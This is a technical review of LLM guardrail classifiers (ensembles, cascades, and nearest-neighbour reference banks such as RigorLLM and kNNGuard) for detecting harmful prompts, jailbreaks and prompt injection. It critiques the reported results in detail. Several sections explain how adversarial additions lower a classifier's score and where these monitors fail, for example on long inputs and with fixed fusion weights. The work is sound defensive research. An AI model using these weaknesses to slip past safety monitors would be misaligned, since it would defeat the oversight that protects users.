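The loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. The learning rate η, which the team set to 0.05, controls how quickly the weights change. Suppose there are two members and only the second makes a mistake. Its weight falls to 0.951, and its chance of being picked next time drops from 50% to 48.7%. Once it has made 20 more mistakes than the first member, the system picks the first 73% of the time. When the difference reaches 60 mistakes, that rises to 95%.

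This method has a proven upper bound on its regret, the expected number of extra mistakes it makes compared with the single member that turns out to be best overall. After *T* messages with *K* members, the regret is at most a constant times √(*T* ln *K*). With three members, √(*T* ln *K*) is about 105 for 10,000 messages and 1,050 for a million, so the extra mistakes per message shrink towards zero.

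Even with the guarantee, the ensemble may not beat its best member. The ensemble uses only one member's label at a time, so if all the members miss the same message, it does too. The guarantee defines the best member over the whole period, so the ensemble can be slow to switch when the traffic changes. Mistakes are also counted against the feedback, which can itself be wrong.

Constant feedback is expensive, so Ghosh and colleagues suggest alternating between two phases. During a short adaptation phase, all the members run and people review the labels. Only the best member then runs for a much longer phase. The guarantee doesn't cover the longer phase, because it has no feedback to correct the choice of member.

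The team ran the method on OpenAI's test set one prompt at a time, with GPT-4 providing the feedback, and its performance approached that of the best member. The paper only plots this result and gives no F1 for the ensemble, so it is hard to say how much a deployer would gain over testing the three members on a few hundred labelled messages and choosing one. A variant of the method adds an amount to every weight after each update so that a member with a bad record can recover faster. The paper calls this amount random, but its printed formula gives a constant of about 0.98. NVIDIA's follow-up, Aegis 2.0 (2025), added a larger dataset and 8-billion-parameter guardrail classifiers, according to Stepanov and Smechov.

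### Many decision trees on one encoder

An ensemble can also replace just the classification layer. *JavelinGuard* (Datta and Rajasekar, 2025) compared several ways of classifying one encoder's embeddings to detect jailbreaks and prompt injection. One hybrid used a random forest, in which 100 decision trees vote. Another used XGBoost, which builds 100 trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. The single models used either a linear layer or deeper neural layers.

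In the table, ToxicChat's labels mark jailbreaks rather than toxicity. JavelinBench is the researchers' own set of borderline cases, and ImprovedLLM mixes attacks with harmless prompts.

| Classification layer | ToxicChat, false positive rate | ToxicChat, missed | JavelinBench, false positive rate | JavelinBench, missed | ImprovedLLM, false positive rate | ImprovedLLM, missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
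| Linear | 2.2% | 25% | 9.1% | 16% | 3.4% | 21% |
| Random forest | 0.7% | 48% | 5.7% | 27% | 6.7% | 61% |
| XGBoost | 1.0% | 47% | 2.7% | 28% | 4.7% | 61% |
| Deeper neural layers | 1.2% | 2% | 4.4% | 8% | 0.5% | 1% |

On ToxicChat and JavelinBench, the hybrids raise fewer false alarms than the linear layer but miss more attacks, much like the effect of raising the threshold. On ImprovedLLM, they are worse on both counts. The deeper neural layers miss far fewer attacks than either hybrid on all three test sets. The random forest was also slow on some tests, taking 85 milliseconds per ToxicChat prompt compared with 21 for the linear layer.

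Shared errors may explain the hybrids' poor results. All the trees use the same embedding, so if the encoder places an attack among harmless prompts, most of the trees will probably misclassify it. Training differences may matter too, because the hybrids' encoder had three passes through the data and the version with deeper layers had five.

### Cascades

In a cascade, one classifier checks every message and passes only the suspicious ones to a second classifier, which is more accurate but uses more compute. The average compute per message is the first classifier's compute plus the second's multiplied by the share of messages passed on. If the first classifier uses a third as much compute as the second and passes on 10% of messages, the cascade uses 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of the compute needed to run the second on every message.

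A cascade usually blocks a message only if both stages flag it, so anything the first stage misses gets through. The first stage therefore needs a low threshold. This produces many false alarms, but they add some computation instead of blocking users.

Anthropic uses this design to stop people from getting its Claude models to help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its first system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and raised the share of refused conversations by 0.38 percentage points. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe its replacement, which works in three steps:

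1. A linear probe checks every exchange while Claude is writing its response. The probe multiplies Claude's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, by learned weights and adds them up. For a typical mid-sized model this takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier.
2. If the probe's score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to a guardrail classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It reads the response together with the prompt, which exposes harmful answers written in code words.
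3. The final raw score is 0.55 times the probe's plus 0.45 times the classifier's.

During a month of real traffic, the probe passed about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage. The full system flagged 0.05% of all exchanges, which would have ended in a refusal. Nobody had labelled this traffic, so the 0.05% may include correct flags as well as false positives.

The team also paid outside testers to look for attacks, and counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got detailed answers to at least six of eight forbidden questions. "Previous design" is the team's own rebuild of the first system, with separate classifiers for prompts and responses.

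| System | Relative cost | High-risk vulnerabilities | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous design | 100 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads prompt and response | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two such classifiers | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final system uses about 40 times less compute than the single classifier, but only part of the saving comes from the cascade. In the third row, a more efficient second-stage model accounts for a factor of 3 in the 5.4-fold saving, which leaves about 1.8 for the cascade and other changes. The probe then cuts compute by a further factor of 8 because it reuses computations that Claude has already made. Anthropic estimates that the system would add roughly 1% to the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4.0.

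The evidence for better protection is weaker. At the previous design's rate, 198,000 queries would have turned up 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, but there would be about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The test questions, the rewards and the protected Claude model also changed between some of the trials. The results are good evidence that the system uses much less compute without being obviously easier to break. Anthropic also reports an 87% drop in refusals relative to the published 0.38% figure, but the drop is only about a third relative to the team's own rebuild of the old design.

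A separate experiment on about 7,000 recorded attack attempts tests the ensemble more directly, because the team set every system to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations. Averaging the probe with the Haiku-based classifier stopped more attacks than either did alone, and more than averaging the Haiku-based classifier with a smaller one. The team chose the averaging weights on the test data, which inflates the result, but equal weights did nearly as well.

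The Haiku-based classifier's scores correlated less with the probe's than with the smaller classifier's, although all three were trained on similar data. The probe probably makes different errors because it uses different information, Claude's own activations. A kNN predictor, which looks up labelled examples, might also make different errors from the other classifiers in an ensemble.

### Predicting when a decision is wrong

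A cascade needs a way to recognise doubtful decisions, and the classifier's own score may be unreliable or unavailable. *CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026), from Microsoft, uses a second model that receives the message and the guardrail classifier's label and predicts whether the label is correct. The team used 13 datasets, mostly of attacks. They left out one dataset at a time, trained or prompted the second model with examples from the others, and tested it on the one left out.

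The table shows each classifier's average accuracy and how accurately three kinds of second model predicted whether that classifier's labels were right. GPT-5.4, a large OpenAI model, received ten labelled examples, and its results are for the best of three prompting methods.

| Guardrail classifier | Its own accuracy | GPT-5.4 | Fine-tuned 14-billion-parameter model | Small network on embeddings |
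|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian, 2 billion | 58% | 84% | 73% | 73% |
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion | 68% | 79% | 76% | 71% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard (OpenAI), 20 billion | 69% | 83% | 76% | 70% |

The columns are comparable because there are only two labels, so predicting that one is wrong amounts to choosing the other. GPT-5.4 is therefore in effect classifying the messages itself. A system that reversed every label it predicted was wrong would be right 84% of the time with Granite Guardian. Faulkner and colleagues compare GPT-5.4 with trusting every label, so their comparison doesn't show whether it would do just as well without seeing the guardrail classifier's label.

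The second models that need less compute are more relevant to a cascade, since they could be used to select which messages go to a stronger classifier. With errors limited to 15% of the decisions the system keeps, the best of these models let it keep between 37.5% and 52% of decisions, depending on the guardrail classifier. The remaining 48% to 62.5% would go to the stronger classifier. That share could be much smaller in ordinary traffic, which contains far fewer attacks than these datasets.

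Setting the threshold is harder because the second models' confidence differed from their accuracy by at least 20 percentage points on average on datasets they hadn't seen. Finding a threshold that keeps errors below 15% therefore again requires labelled messages from the deployer's own traffic. CorrectGuard is meant for services whose privacy rules prevent anyone from reading that traffic, so these services may have no labelled messages.

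## How are nearest-neighbour predictions added to a classifier's output?

The system usually takes a weighted average of the guardrail classifier's score and a k-nearest-neighbour (kNN) probability, which it computes from the labels of the examples closest to the new message. *RigorLLM* (Yuan, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) describes an early and detailed example. In its tests, kNN improved decisions on ordinary messages only slightly. It made a much larger difference on harmful prompts with extra text meant to get them past a classifier, but those tests contained no safe prompts. The team also gave kNN a different weight on each test set, which a deployer with a single stream of messages can't do.

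### Turning neighbours into a probability

The simplest form of kNN is a vote. The program computes the new message's embedding and finds the *k* closest embeddings in the reference bank. With labels of 1 for unsafe and 0 for safe, Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2017), in *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples*, write the rule as: choose 1 if

*Y*₁ + *Y*₂ + … + *Y*ₖ ≥ *k*/2

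where *Y*₁ is the label of the closest example, *Y*₂ the label of the next closest, and so on. Dividing the sum by *k* gives a score between 0 and 1. If 12 of 16 neighbours are unsafe, the score is 0.75.

A plain vote counts a near-identical example the same as a distant one. *Retrieval-Augmented Classification with Decoupled Representation* (2023), which is about text classification in general, uses a probabilistic form that gives closer neighbours more influence:

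*P*(unsafe) = sum of e^(−*d*/*T*) over the unsafe neighbours / sum of e^(−*d*/*T*) over all *k* neighbours

Here *d* is a neighbour's distance from the message, and the temperature *T* controls how quickly a neighbour's influence falls with distance. Suppose the closest neighbour is unsafe, at a distance of 0.2, and the next two are safe, both at 0.4. A plain vote gives the unsafe class 0.33. With *T* = 0.1, the probabilistic form gives it 0.79, because the closest neighbour carries most of the weight. With *T* = 1, it gives 0.38, close to the plain vote.

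This formula uses only the differences between distances, so a kNN predictor of this kind can give a label a very high probability even when the message is unlike anything in the bank. If all three neighbours in the example were 2 units further away, the message would resemble none of the stored messages, but the probability would be exactly the same.

*Robust Adaptation of Large Multimodal Models for Retrieval Augmented Hateful Meme Detection* (2025) weights each neighbour's vote by its similarity to the input. It adds the similarities of the hateful neighbours, subtracts those of the harmless ones, and applies the sigmoid function to the total. With one hateful neighbour at a similarity of 0.8 and two harmless ones at 0.6, the total is −0.4 and the score is 0.40. However, the total grows with *k*, so sixteen hateful neighbours at a similarity of only 0.6 give a total of 9.6 and a score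 of 0.9999. A developer would need to calibrate this score before averaging it with a classifier's.

### RigorLLM's reference bank

RigorLLM's bank has 20 harmful categories and one safe category. Eleven harmful categories come from HEx-PHI, a public set of 330 harmful instructions. Eight come from OpenAI's moderation test set and one from ToxicChat. The team put samples from OpenAI's set and ToxicChat in the bank and tested on the rest. The safe category contains 1,000 questions from HotpotQA, a set of general knowledge questions, and 80 from MT-bench, a test of chatbots. Few of these questions would look unsafe, so the bank probably has few hard negatives unless the samples supplied some.

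Llama Guard produces the embeddings. The team runs each text through it and takes the model's internal numbers at the last token.

A few hundred harmful examples leave large gaps between embeddings, so Yuan and colleagues generate more examples without having a language model write any text. Each one is a "soft sequence", which has a score for every token in the vocabulary at each position instead of a single token. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. A program can adjust a soft sequence in small steps, which it can't do with whole words.

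The team measures the quality of a soft sequence *x* with an energy function, in which lower is better:

*E*(*x*) = −(λ₁ · similarity + λ₂ · fluency)

The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between two terms:

- Similarity is the sum of the cosine similarities between the embedding of *x* and the embedding of every collected example in the chosen harmful category.
- Fluency compares the token probabilities in *x* with those that Llama 2 predicts from the preceding positions. It is minus the sum of the cross-entropies between the two over all positions, so it is higher when *x* reads more like natural text.

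The method treats the probability of each soft sequence as proportional to e^(−*E*), so one with an energy of 2 is about 2.7 times as likely as one with an energy of 3. To draw samples with roughly these probabilities, the team uses Langevin dynamics, a procedure that repeats one update many times:

new *x* = old *x* − η · (gradient of *E* at old *x*) + random noise

The gradient measures how the energy changes as each score in *x* changes, and η is the step size. If a score of 1.00 has a gradient of −4 and η is 0.1, the gradient step raises the score to 1.40, and noise of −0.05 then lowers it to 1.35. Without the noise, each run would settle into the nearest point of low energy, and many results would be alike.

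Finally, Llama Guard computes the embeddings of the finished soft sequences, and the team adds them to the bank under the chosen category. In the main setup, each harmful category gets 100 generated embeddings, about 2,000 in total. The team never converts the soft sequences into text, so it avoids the refusals that other teams met when they asked language models for harmful examples. But this also leaves no text for a person or another model to check, so a generated embedding keeps its harmful label even if its soft sequence has become harmless.

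The similarity term also favours candidates near the middle of a category. Suppose a category has two examples with embeddings (1, 0) and (0, 1). A candidate that matches either one has a total similarity of 1 + 0 = 1, while a candidate halfway between them scores 0.71 + 0.71 = 1.41. The generated embeddings should therefore fill gaps between known examples more than they extend the category to new kinds of harm, though the noise and the fluency term partly counteract this.

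### From a message to a decision

RigorLLM handles a new message in four steps:

1. It adds a fixed string, the "safe suffix", to the end of the message. The team optimised this string in advance to make a language model less likely to comply with harmful requests.
2. A language model writes *m* paraphrases and summaries of the result. The main setup uses three.
3. kNN, with *k* = 16, and Llama Guard each score all *m* + 1 texts, and the system averages each member's scores.
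4. The system takes a weighted average of the two members' results.

For kNN, with *q*₀ as the probability for the original text and *q*₁ to *q*ₘ as those for its rewrites, the average in step 3 is

*p*(kNN) = (*q*₀ + *q*₁ + … + *q*ₘ) / (*m* + 1)

and the same formula gives *p*(LLM) for Llama Guard. (The paper divides by *m*, which must be a slip. With three rewrites, four probabilities of 0.9 would then average 1.2.) Step 4 is

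fused probability = α · *p*(kNN) + (1 − α) · *p*(LLM)

where α is the weight of kNN.

Both members produce a probability for every category. Llama Guard's probability for the safe category is 1 minus the sum of its probabilities for the harmful ones. RigorLLM names the category with the highest fused probability. It decides between safe and unsafe by adding up the fused probabilities of the harmful categories and comparing the total with a threshold. The two decisions can disagree. For example, if six of 16 neighbours are safe and the other ten are split four, three, two and one among four harmful categories, "safe" is the most common category even though 62.5% of the neighbours are harmful.

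In one of the paper's examples, a prompt about planning a crime has an adversarial addition, text meant to make a model misjudge it. Llama Guard gives it a 0.073 probability of being unsafe, and kNN gives it 0.938. Take two illustrative values of α and a threshold of 0.5:

- With α = 0.5, the fused probability is 0.5 × 0.938 + 0.5 × 0.073 = 0.51, and the system flags the message.
- With α = 0.4, it is 0.4 × 0.938 + 0.6 × 0.073 = 0.42, and the message gets through.

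The paper doesn't specify how kNN turns 16 neighbours into a probability, but 0.938 is 15/16, which is what a plain vote would give if 15 neighbours were harmful. If so, one more safe neighbour in the 16 would lower kNN's probability to 0.875 and the fused probability at α = 0.5 to 0.47, so a single stored label would determine whether the system catches this prompt.

These figures are for the prompt without the safe suffix. With the suffix, kNN's probability rises to 1.0 and Llama Guard's to 0.202, so the combined probability at α = 0.5 is 0.60, which is further above the decision threshold.

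### Results on ordinary messages

The table compares RigorLLM with other tools of its time. Perspective is Google's tool for detecting toxic comments.

| Classifier | OpenAI's test set, AUPRC | OpenAI's test set, F1 | ToxicChat, AUPRC | ToxicChat, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 0.836 | 76.5 | 0.716 | 22.1 |
| Perspective | 0.757 | 69.5 | 0.636 | 26.7 |
| Llama Guard | 0.816 | 73.8 | 0.798 | 60.9 |
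| RigorLLM | 0.841 | 79.1 | 0.869 | 74.9 |

On ToxicChat, RigorLLM's F1 is 14 points above Llama Guard's. The 23% improvement reported in the paper is relative. The comparison favours RigorLLM because its bank contains labelled ToxicChat messages and Llama Guard had none. Even Lin and colleagues' small encoder, trained on ToxicChat, came within 3 points of RigorLLM's F1. Fine-tuning Llama Guard on the messages in the bank would have shown whether kNN uses them better than ordinary training does.

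The gain on OpenAI's test set is smaller, and it depends on how well Llama Guard does alone. Yuan and colleagues measured Llama Guard's AUPRC as 0.816, but Inan and colleagues reported at least 0.837. The two teams didn't test on identical prompts, because RigorLLM's bank used some of OpenAI's. Still, the difference between these baselines is almost as large as RigorLLM's gain of 0.025.

To find out what each part contributes, the team removed one part at a time and tested the rest on OpenAI's set.

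| System | AUPRC | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| RigorLLM | 0.841 | 79.1 |
| without the safe suffix | 0.842 | 78.4 |
| without kNN | 0.835 | 76.5 |
| without Llama Guard's predictions | 0.813 | 73.1 |
| without paraphrases and summaries | 0.832 | 72.3 |

Removing kNN lowers F1 by 2.6 points, while removing the paraphrases and summaries lowers it by 6.8. Much of the larger drop may come from a poorly placed threshold, because AUPRC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, falls by only 0.009. Llama Guard's own predictions matter most for AUPRC.

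The rewrites and the suffix account for about half of RigorLLM's F1 gain over plain Llama Guard, and for 0.019 of the 0.025 gain in AUPRC. A developer could use both without kNN. Increasing the number of rewrites from three to nine raises AUPRC slightly, from 0.841 to 0.848, but a language model has to generate each rewrite and Llama Guard has to classify it.

kNN's contribution also depends on the generated embeddings. AUPRC on what appears to be the same test set rises with the number generated per category:

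| Generated embeddings per category | AUPRC |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.812 |
| 20 | 0.815 |
| 60 | 0.830 |
| 100 | 0.841 |
| 200 | 0.843 |

Without kNN, the system scored 0.835. A bank of only real examples therefore made the ranking of messages worse than no bank, and kNN began to help only somewhere above 60 generated embeddings per category. The team probably kept α fixed in this experiment, since a search over α could have set the weight to zero when the bank hurt the ranking.

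The largest Qwen3Guard model, released in 2025, has a higher F1 than RigorLLM on both test sets in its loose mode, without kNN. It is unclear whether adding a reference bank would improve a classifier that strong, because the classifier and the kNN predictor would be less evenly matched.

### Prompts with adversarial additions

kNN matters far more on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests. The team added four adversarial strings to the requests and measured the share that each version of RigorLLM detected.

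| System | Share detected, across the four strings |
|---|---|
| RigorLLM | 99–100% |
| without Llama Guard's predictions | 99–100% |
| without paraphrases and summaries | 99–100% |
| without the safe suffix | 96–100% |
| without kNN | 75–81% |

Removing kNN is the only change that seriously hurts performance. Removing Llama Guard's predictions doesn't hurt it, so the result supports using kNN but not combining the two. On this test, averaging works as long as it doesn't dilute kNN's predictions too much.

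Llama Guard's detection rate on the string aimed specifically at it is uncertain, because one version of the paper reports 0% in the main results and 82% in the ablation. The scores for the RigorLLM variants don't have this discrepancy, so the effect of removing kNN is clearer than the size of RigorLLM's advantage over Llama Guard.

Yuan and colleagues think kNN resists these additions because the meaning of the request stays the same, which keeps its embedding close to those of similar harmful requests. This could work even when the classifier's prediction changes. As an invented example, suppose a harmful request has the embedding (5, 4, 3, 2), and the classifier applies the sigmoid function to the last number only, giving a score of 0.88. An adversarial addition changes the last number to −2.5, and the score falls to 0.08. But the cosine similarity between the old and new embeddings is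 still 0.82, so kNN may well find the same harmful neighbours.

kNN theory only partly supports this explanation. The paper cites Wang and colleagues for the claim that kNN is robust, but their result depends on *k* and on how certain the labels are. A fixed *k* is enough for robustness when labels are certain, but when similar messages have mixed labels, the smallest change that can reverse the vote shrinks to zero as the bank grows.

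In a region where 70% of stored examples are unsafe, the prediction with *k* = 1 is "safe" at 30% of points. With *k* = 16, a safe majority still occurs in about 2.6% of neighbourhoods. A large bank has many separate neighbourhoods within a short distance of any message, so at least one of them nearly always has a safe majority.

Wang and colleagues prove that kNN becomes as robust as the best possible classifier if *k* grows at least as fast as √(*dn* log *n*), where *d* is the length of the embeddings and *n* is the number of stored examples. Llama Guard's embeddings have 4,096 numbers, and RigorLLM's bank has roughly 3,500 examples. Ignoring constant factors, the formula gives a *k* of about 10,800, three times the size of the bank, whereas RigorLLM uses 16. The theory therefore gives some reason to expect robustness on blunt requests like those in AdvBench, whose labels are hardly in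 doubt, but none on borderline messages. It also assumes that an attacker can change the embedding only slightly, but a small change to a text can move its embedding a long way.

The same paper proposes a remedy for small *k*, which is to delete stored examples until no two with opposite labels lie close together, while keeping those whose labels the surrounding examples clearly support. The prediction is then the label of the single nearest remaining example. For a guardrail classifier, this could delete many hard negatives, which by definition lie close to unsafe messages.

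RigorLLM's near-perfect detection rate was measured on adversarial strings aimed at other models, and the paper accepts that a future attack designed for the whole system might succeed. An attacker who knew about the bank would have a reason to change the whole embedding, not only the part that affects Llama Guard's verdict.

The test also has no safe prompts, so a system that flagged every message containing a strange string would score 100%. RigorLLM could be doing this, because all of its generated embeddings have harmful labels and come from soft sequences, which may not resemble normal text. Odd-looking messages could therefore end up near them regardless of content. The safe suffix provides some evidence against this, since RigorLLM adds it to every message, including harmless ones, and removing it barely changed the scores on OpenAI's test set. However, kNN had a low weight there.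 Adding the four adversarial strings to harmless questions and counting the false alarms would be a simple and much better check.

### Two predictors, one encoder

RigorLLM's two ensemble members may share many mistakes because both depend on Llama Guard. One member is Llama Guard itself, and the other is a kNN classifier that searches Llama Guard's embeddings. These embeddings are apparently the same last-token hidden states from which Llama Guard computes its verdict, so kNN is in effect a second classification layer on the same encoder, much like the random forest in *JavelinGuard*.

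Llama Guard's verdict and the nearest-neighbour prediction can still disagree, as the adversarial example shows, because the verdict uses only part of the information in the embedding. But if Llama Guard's training left it unable to distinguish quoted hate speech from real hate speech, messages of both kinds would probably have similar embeddings, and the two methods would make the same error.

The ablation on OpenAI's set suggests that kNN and Llama Guard make many of the same errors. Each ranks messages fairly well alone, with an AUPRC of 0.813 for kNN and 0.835 for Llama Guard, both with paraphrases and the suffix. Together they reach only 0.841. The paper doesn't report how often both fail on the same messages, which would measure the overlap directly. Repeating the test with embeddings from an unrelated encoder would show whether making the two more independent helps.

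### Choosing the weight

Yuan and colleagues chose *k* and α by grid search, which tries many values and keeps the best. They don't say which data they used to compare the values. The best α varied greatly, from 0.23 on OpenAI's test set to 0.5 on AdvBench and 0.87 on ToxicChat.

If the search used the test data, the ablation is weaker evidence that adding kNN helps. An α of 0 gives Llama Guard's prediction and an α of 1 gives kNN's. If the search includes both values, the best α on a test set can't do worse than the better of the two, and it will nearly always do slightly better by chance. The 0.006 that kNN adds to AUPRC on OpenAI's set is small enough for this to matter. Chance can't explain the result on AdvBench, where the difference is about 20 percentage points.

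The samples in the bank would also be a poor choice for tuning, because each message's closest neighbour would be itself, with the correct label, and kNN would look more accurate than it is.

The three weights produce very different systems. With a threshold of 0.5:

| α | Used on | What it takes to flag a message | Fused probability for the crime prompt, with suffix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.23 | OpenAI's test set | Llama Guard must give at least 0.35, even if kNN is certain | 0.39 |
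| 0.5 | AdvBench | The two probabilities must average more than 0.5 | 0.60 |
| 0.87 | ToxicChat | kNN nearly always decides | 0.90 |

With the weight α that worked best on OpenAI's test set, RigorLLM would miss the adversarial prompt that the paper uses to demonstrate its robustness. A deployer has to choose one α before knowing whether the next message is an ordinary question or an attack. The paper doesn't report how a single α performs on all three test sets, so one system may not achieve both the good F1 scores and the 100% detection rate.

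The large kNN weight on ToxicChat, where the bank contains messages from the same source, suggests that kNN should get more weight when the bank resembles the traffic. The hateful meme detector instead uses its kNN vote specifically for memes from outside its training data, where the trained classification layer is likely to be less reliable. Both choices make sense if the weight should depend on whether kNN or the trained classifier is more accurate on the messages being classified, which differs between deployments.

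*Beyond the Prompt* (2026) describes a cleaner way to set a weight. Its jailbreak detector takes a weighted average of the scores from a prompt classifier and a response classifier, with no kNN component. The method tries 99 weights from 0.01 to 0.99, each with many thresholds, and compares them only on validation data held out from the training set. Choosing the weight and threshold together is sensible because changing the weight also shifts the combined scores. A deployer of a system like RigorLLM could do the same with a few hundred labelled messages from its own traffic, provided that none are also in the bank and some contain adversarial additions.

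### Other ways to use neighbours

A fixed α gives kNN the same influence whether the closest stored example is nearly identical or completely unrelated. *Like a Good Nearest Neighbor* (2023) introduces LaGoNN, which instead finds the closest training example and adds its label and distance to the text of the new message. It then embeds the combined text and passes the embedding to a classifier trained on texts with the same kind of additions. The classifier can therefore learn to give weight to a harmful neighbour at a distance of 0.1 and none to one at 0.9.

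*Class-RAG* (2024) gives the neighbours to a larger model, a moderation classifier built from Llama 3. It always retrieves the nearest safe and unsafe examples, from separate libraries whose entries also contain written explanations, so the classifier can compare a message with similar examples of both kinds.

However, a language model may ignore the neighbours' labels. Yuan and colleagues tested NeMo Guardrails, an NVIDIA toolkit that puts the retrieved neighbours in a language model's prompt as examples. In one case they describe, the neighbours' labels correctly indicated that an adversarial message was a request for misinformation, but the language model labelled it an ordinary task. A weighted average prevents the language model from completely overriding kNN if α is large enough. Fine-tuning the model on inputs that include neighbours, as Class-RAG does, might also reduce the problem.

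Neighbours can also help during training. *Revisiting k-NN for Fine-tuning Pre-trained Language Models* (2023) gives more weight to the training examples that kNN gets wrong when training a classifier. This is another way to find hard examples, but it will also pick up some labelling mistakes because it selects examples whose labels differ from those of similar texts.

More recent guardrails often use kNN as a separate stage or on its own. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) compares each prompt with the three most similar jailbreak prompts in its store, flags close matches, and passes the rest to a second check based on descriptions of known attack strategies. Neighbours can only add flags in this cascade, whereas in RigorLLM's average, safe neighbours can also lower the score of a message that the classifier wrongly rates as harmful. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) offers kNN as one of seven classifiers that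 a developer can choose for the same embeddings. *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* (2026) describes kNNGuard as needing no trained classifier, because it looks for neighbours among the internal states of the LLM that it protects.

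## Can a bank of stored examples replace retraining?

When a guardrail classifier keeps making the same mistake, retraining it means collecting examples, then training, testing and deploying a new version, which can take days or weeks. A developer can often edit a reference bank in minutes without changing any model.

A bank of stored examples can replace retraining for quick fixes. The published experiments hardly test whether a bank can match a classifier retrained on the same examples, so that is much less clear. Banks also work badly on messages that don't resemble their entries, and a message can differ from the entries just by being long.

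### How kNNGuard classifies a message

*kNNGuard* (Abdelfattah, Nasiri and Garraghan, 2026) compares the internal activations a message produces in an ordinary LLM with those produced by just 50 safe and 50 unsafe stored prompts. The steps below follow the description in a later audit, *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts*.

1. The system puts an instruction in front of the message, telling the LLM to judge whether it is allowed. It runs the LLM once and records the activations at the last token in nine evenly spaced layers.
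2. It standardises each number by subtracting the bank's average for that number and dividing by the bank's standard deviation.
3. In each layer, it finds the 13 bank examples with the smallest cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity). Each one votes with a weight of 1 divided by its distance, and the layer's score is the unsafe examples' share of the total weight.
4. It takes a weighted average of the nine layer scores, which gives the activation score.
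5. A small separate encoder called MiniLM turns the message into an embedding. A second kNN vote, on the embeddings of the same 100 examples, gives the embedding score.
6. It combines the two scores.

Suppose the vote in step 3 has only three neighbours, an unsafe one at a distance of 0.2 and two safe ones at 0.4. Their weights are 5, 2.5 and 2.5, so the score is 0.50.

The layer weights in step 4 depend on how well each layer separates the two classes. For each layer, the system calculates

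*J* = squared distance between the average safe and average unsafe example / spread of the examples within the two classes

The softmax function then turns the nine values into weights, which can differ only mildly. For example, a layer with a *J* of 0.5 gets about 1.5 times the weight of one with a *J* of 0.1.

Step 6 uses each score's distance from 0.5 as a measure of confidence. If one score's confidence exceeds the other's by more than 0.1, the system uses the more confident score and ignores the other. Otherwise it blends them:

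fused score = (*c*₁*s*₁ + *c*₂*s*₂) / (*c*₁ + *c*₂)

where *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the scores and *c*₁ and *c*₂ are their confidences. Two examples:

- Scores of 0.70 and 0.35 have confidences of 0.20 and 0.15. The difference is 0.05, so the fused score is (0.20 × 0.70 + 0.15 × 0.35) / 0.35 = 0.55.
- Scores of 0.90 and 0.35 have confidences of 0.40 and 0.15. The difference is 0.25, so the fused score is 0.90.

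Unlike RigorLLM's fixed weight, this rule uses either predictor's score alone when that predictor is highly confident. The switch is abrupt, though. With an embedding score of 0.35, raising the activation score from 0.75 to 0.76 raises the fused score from 0.60 to 0.76.

A bigger problem is that a lopsided vote can be wrong. If the embeddings contained no information about the label and the 13 votes were like coin flips, at least nine would agree 27% of the time, and the system would treat that branch as fairly confident.

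### Accuracy and setup time

*kNNGuard* (2026), from Mindgard, the security company that developed the method with Lancaster University, reports an average F1 of 87.4 over six kinds of input. Three of these are mainly about topic, such as whether a prompt belongs in a coding assistant, and kNNGuard scores between 95 and 99 on them. Its average on the other three (general safety, jailbreaks and prompt injection) works out to about 77. NVIDIA's fine-tuned Nemotron Safety Guard V2 averaged 79.2 on the tests relevant to it, which may not be the same three. The figures show that kNNGuard recognises topics very well, but not that it recognises harm better than a trained classifier.

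The reduction in setup time is more impressive. Building the 100-example bank took 7.95 seconds, and building one of 13,854 prompts took 6.89 minutes. Fine-tuning the same LLM with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters, took 6.97 hours, about 60 times as long as building the larger bank. Abdelfattah and colleagues claim a speed-up of several orders of magnitude, but that seems to require comparing the 100-example bank with training on a far larger set.

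These times exclude writing and labelling the examples, which is usually the slow part. Mindgard also doesn't report the LoRA version's accuracy, which would show how much accuracy a deployer loses by not training.

### What happens when messages are long

The audit, a single-author preprint, tested kNNGuard on inputs of different lengths from Aegis 2.0 and HaluBench, while keeping every bank example at 256 tokens or fewer. Each HaluBench example has a passage, a question and an answer, and the guardrail has to detect hallucinations, which are answers that the passage doesn't support. The table shows AUROC averaged over two LLMs, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4, with about 4 billion parameters each.

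| Test and score | Up to 256 tokens | 257–1,000 tokens | Over 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis 2.0, activation | 0.742 | 0.682 | 0.554 |
| Aegis 2.0, fused | 0.778 | 0.773 | 0.721 |
| HaluBench, activation | 0.994 | 0.710 | 0.556 |
| HaluBench, fused | 0.994 | 0.708 | 0.557 |

On long inputs, the activation branch does little better than guessing. The audit identifies three causes:

- **Shifted activations.** The LLM's activations change as a text gets longer, so a long message can land far from every short example regardless of its content. Trained detectors have a related weakness: Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, found that those reading internal activations can rely on a text's length and position in the conversation.
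- **Truncation.** MiniLM reads only the first 256 tokens. HaluBench puts the passage first, so on every long input the encoder never reaches the answer it is supposed to check.
- **Dilution.** The activations at the last token have to represent the whole message, and one harmful sentence may barely affect them.

Length alone may not explain the shift on HaluBench. With Qwen3.5, the average supported example in the bank has a cosine similarity of 0.84 to the average supported short input, 0.18 to the medium average and 0.26 to the long average. The shift is no larger for long inputs than for medium ones, yet the activation branch ranks medium inputs much better. HaluBench also combines six datasets, and all the short examples in the bank came from one of them, so the longer inputs probably differ from the bank in source as well as length.

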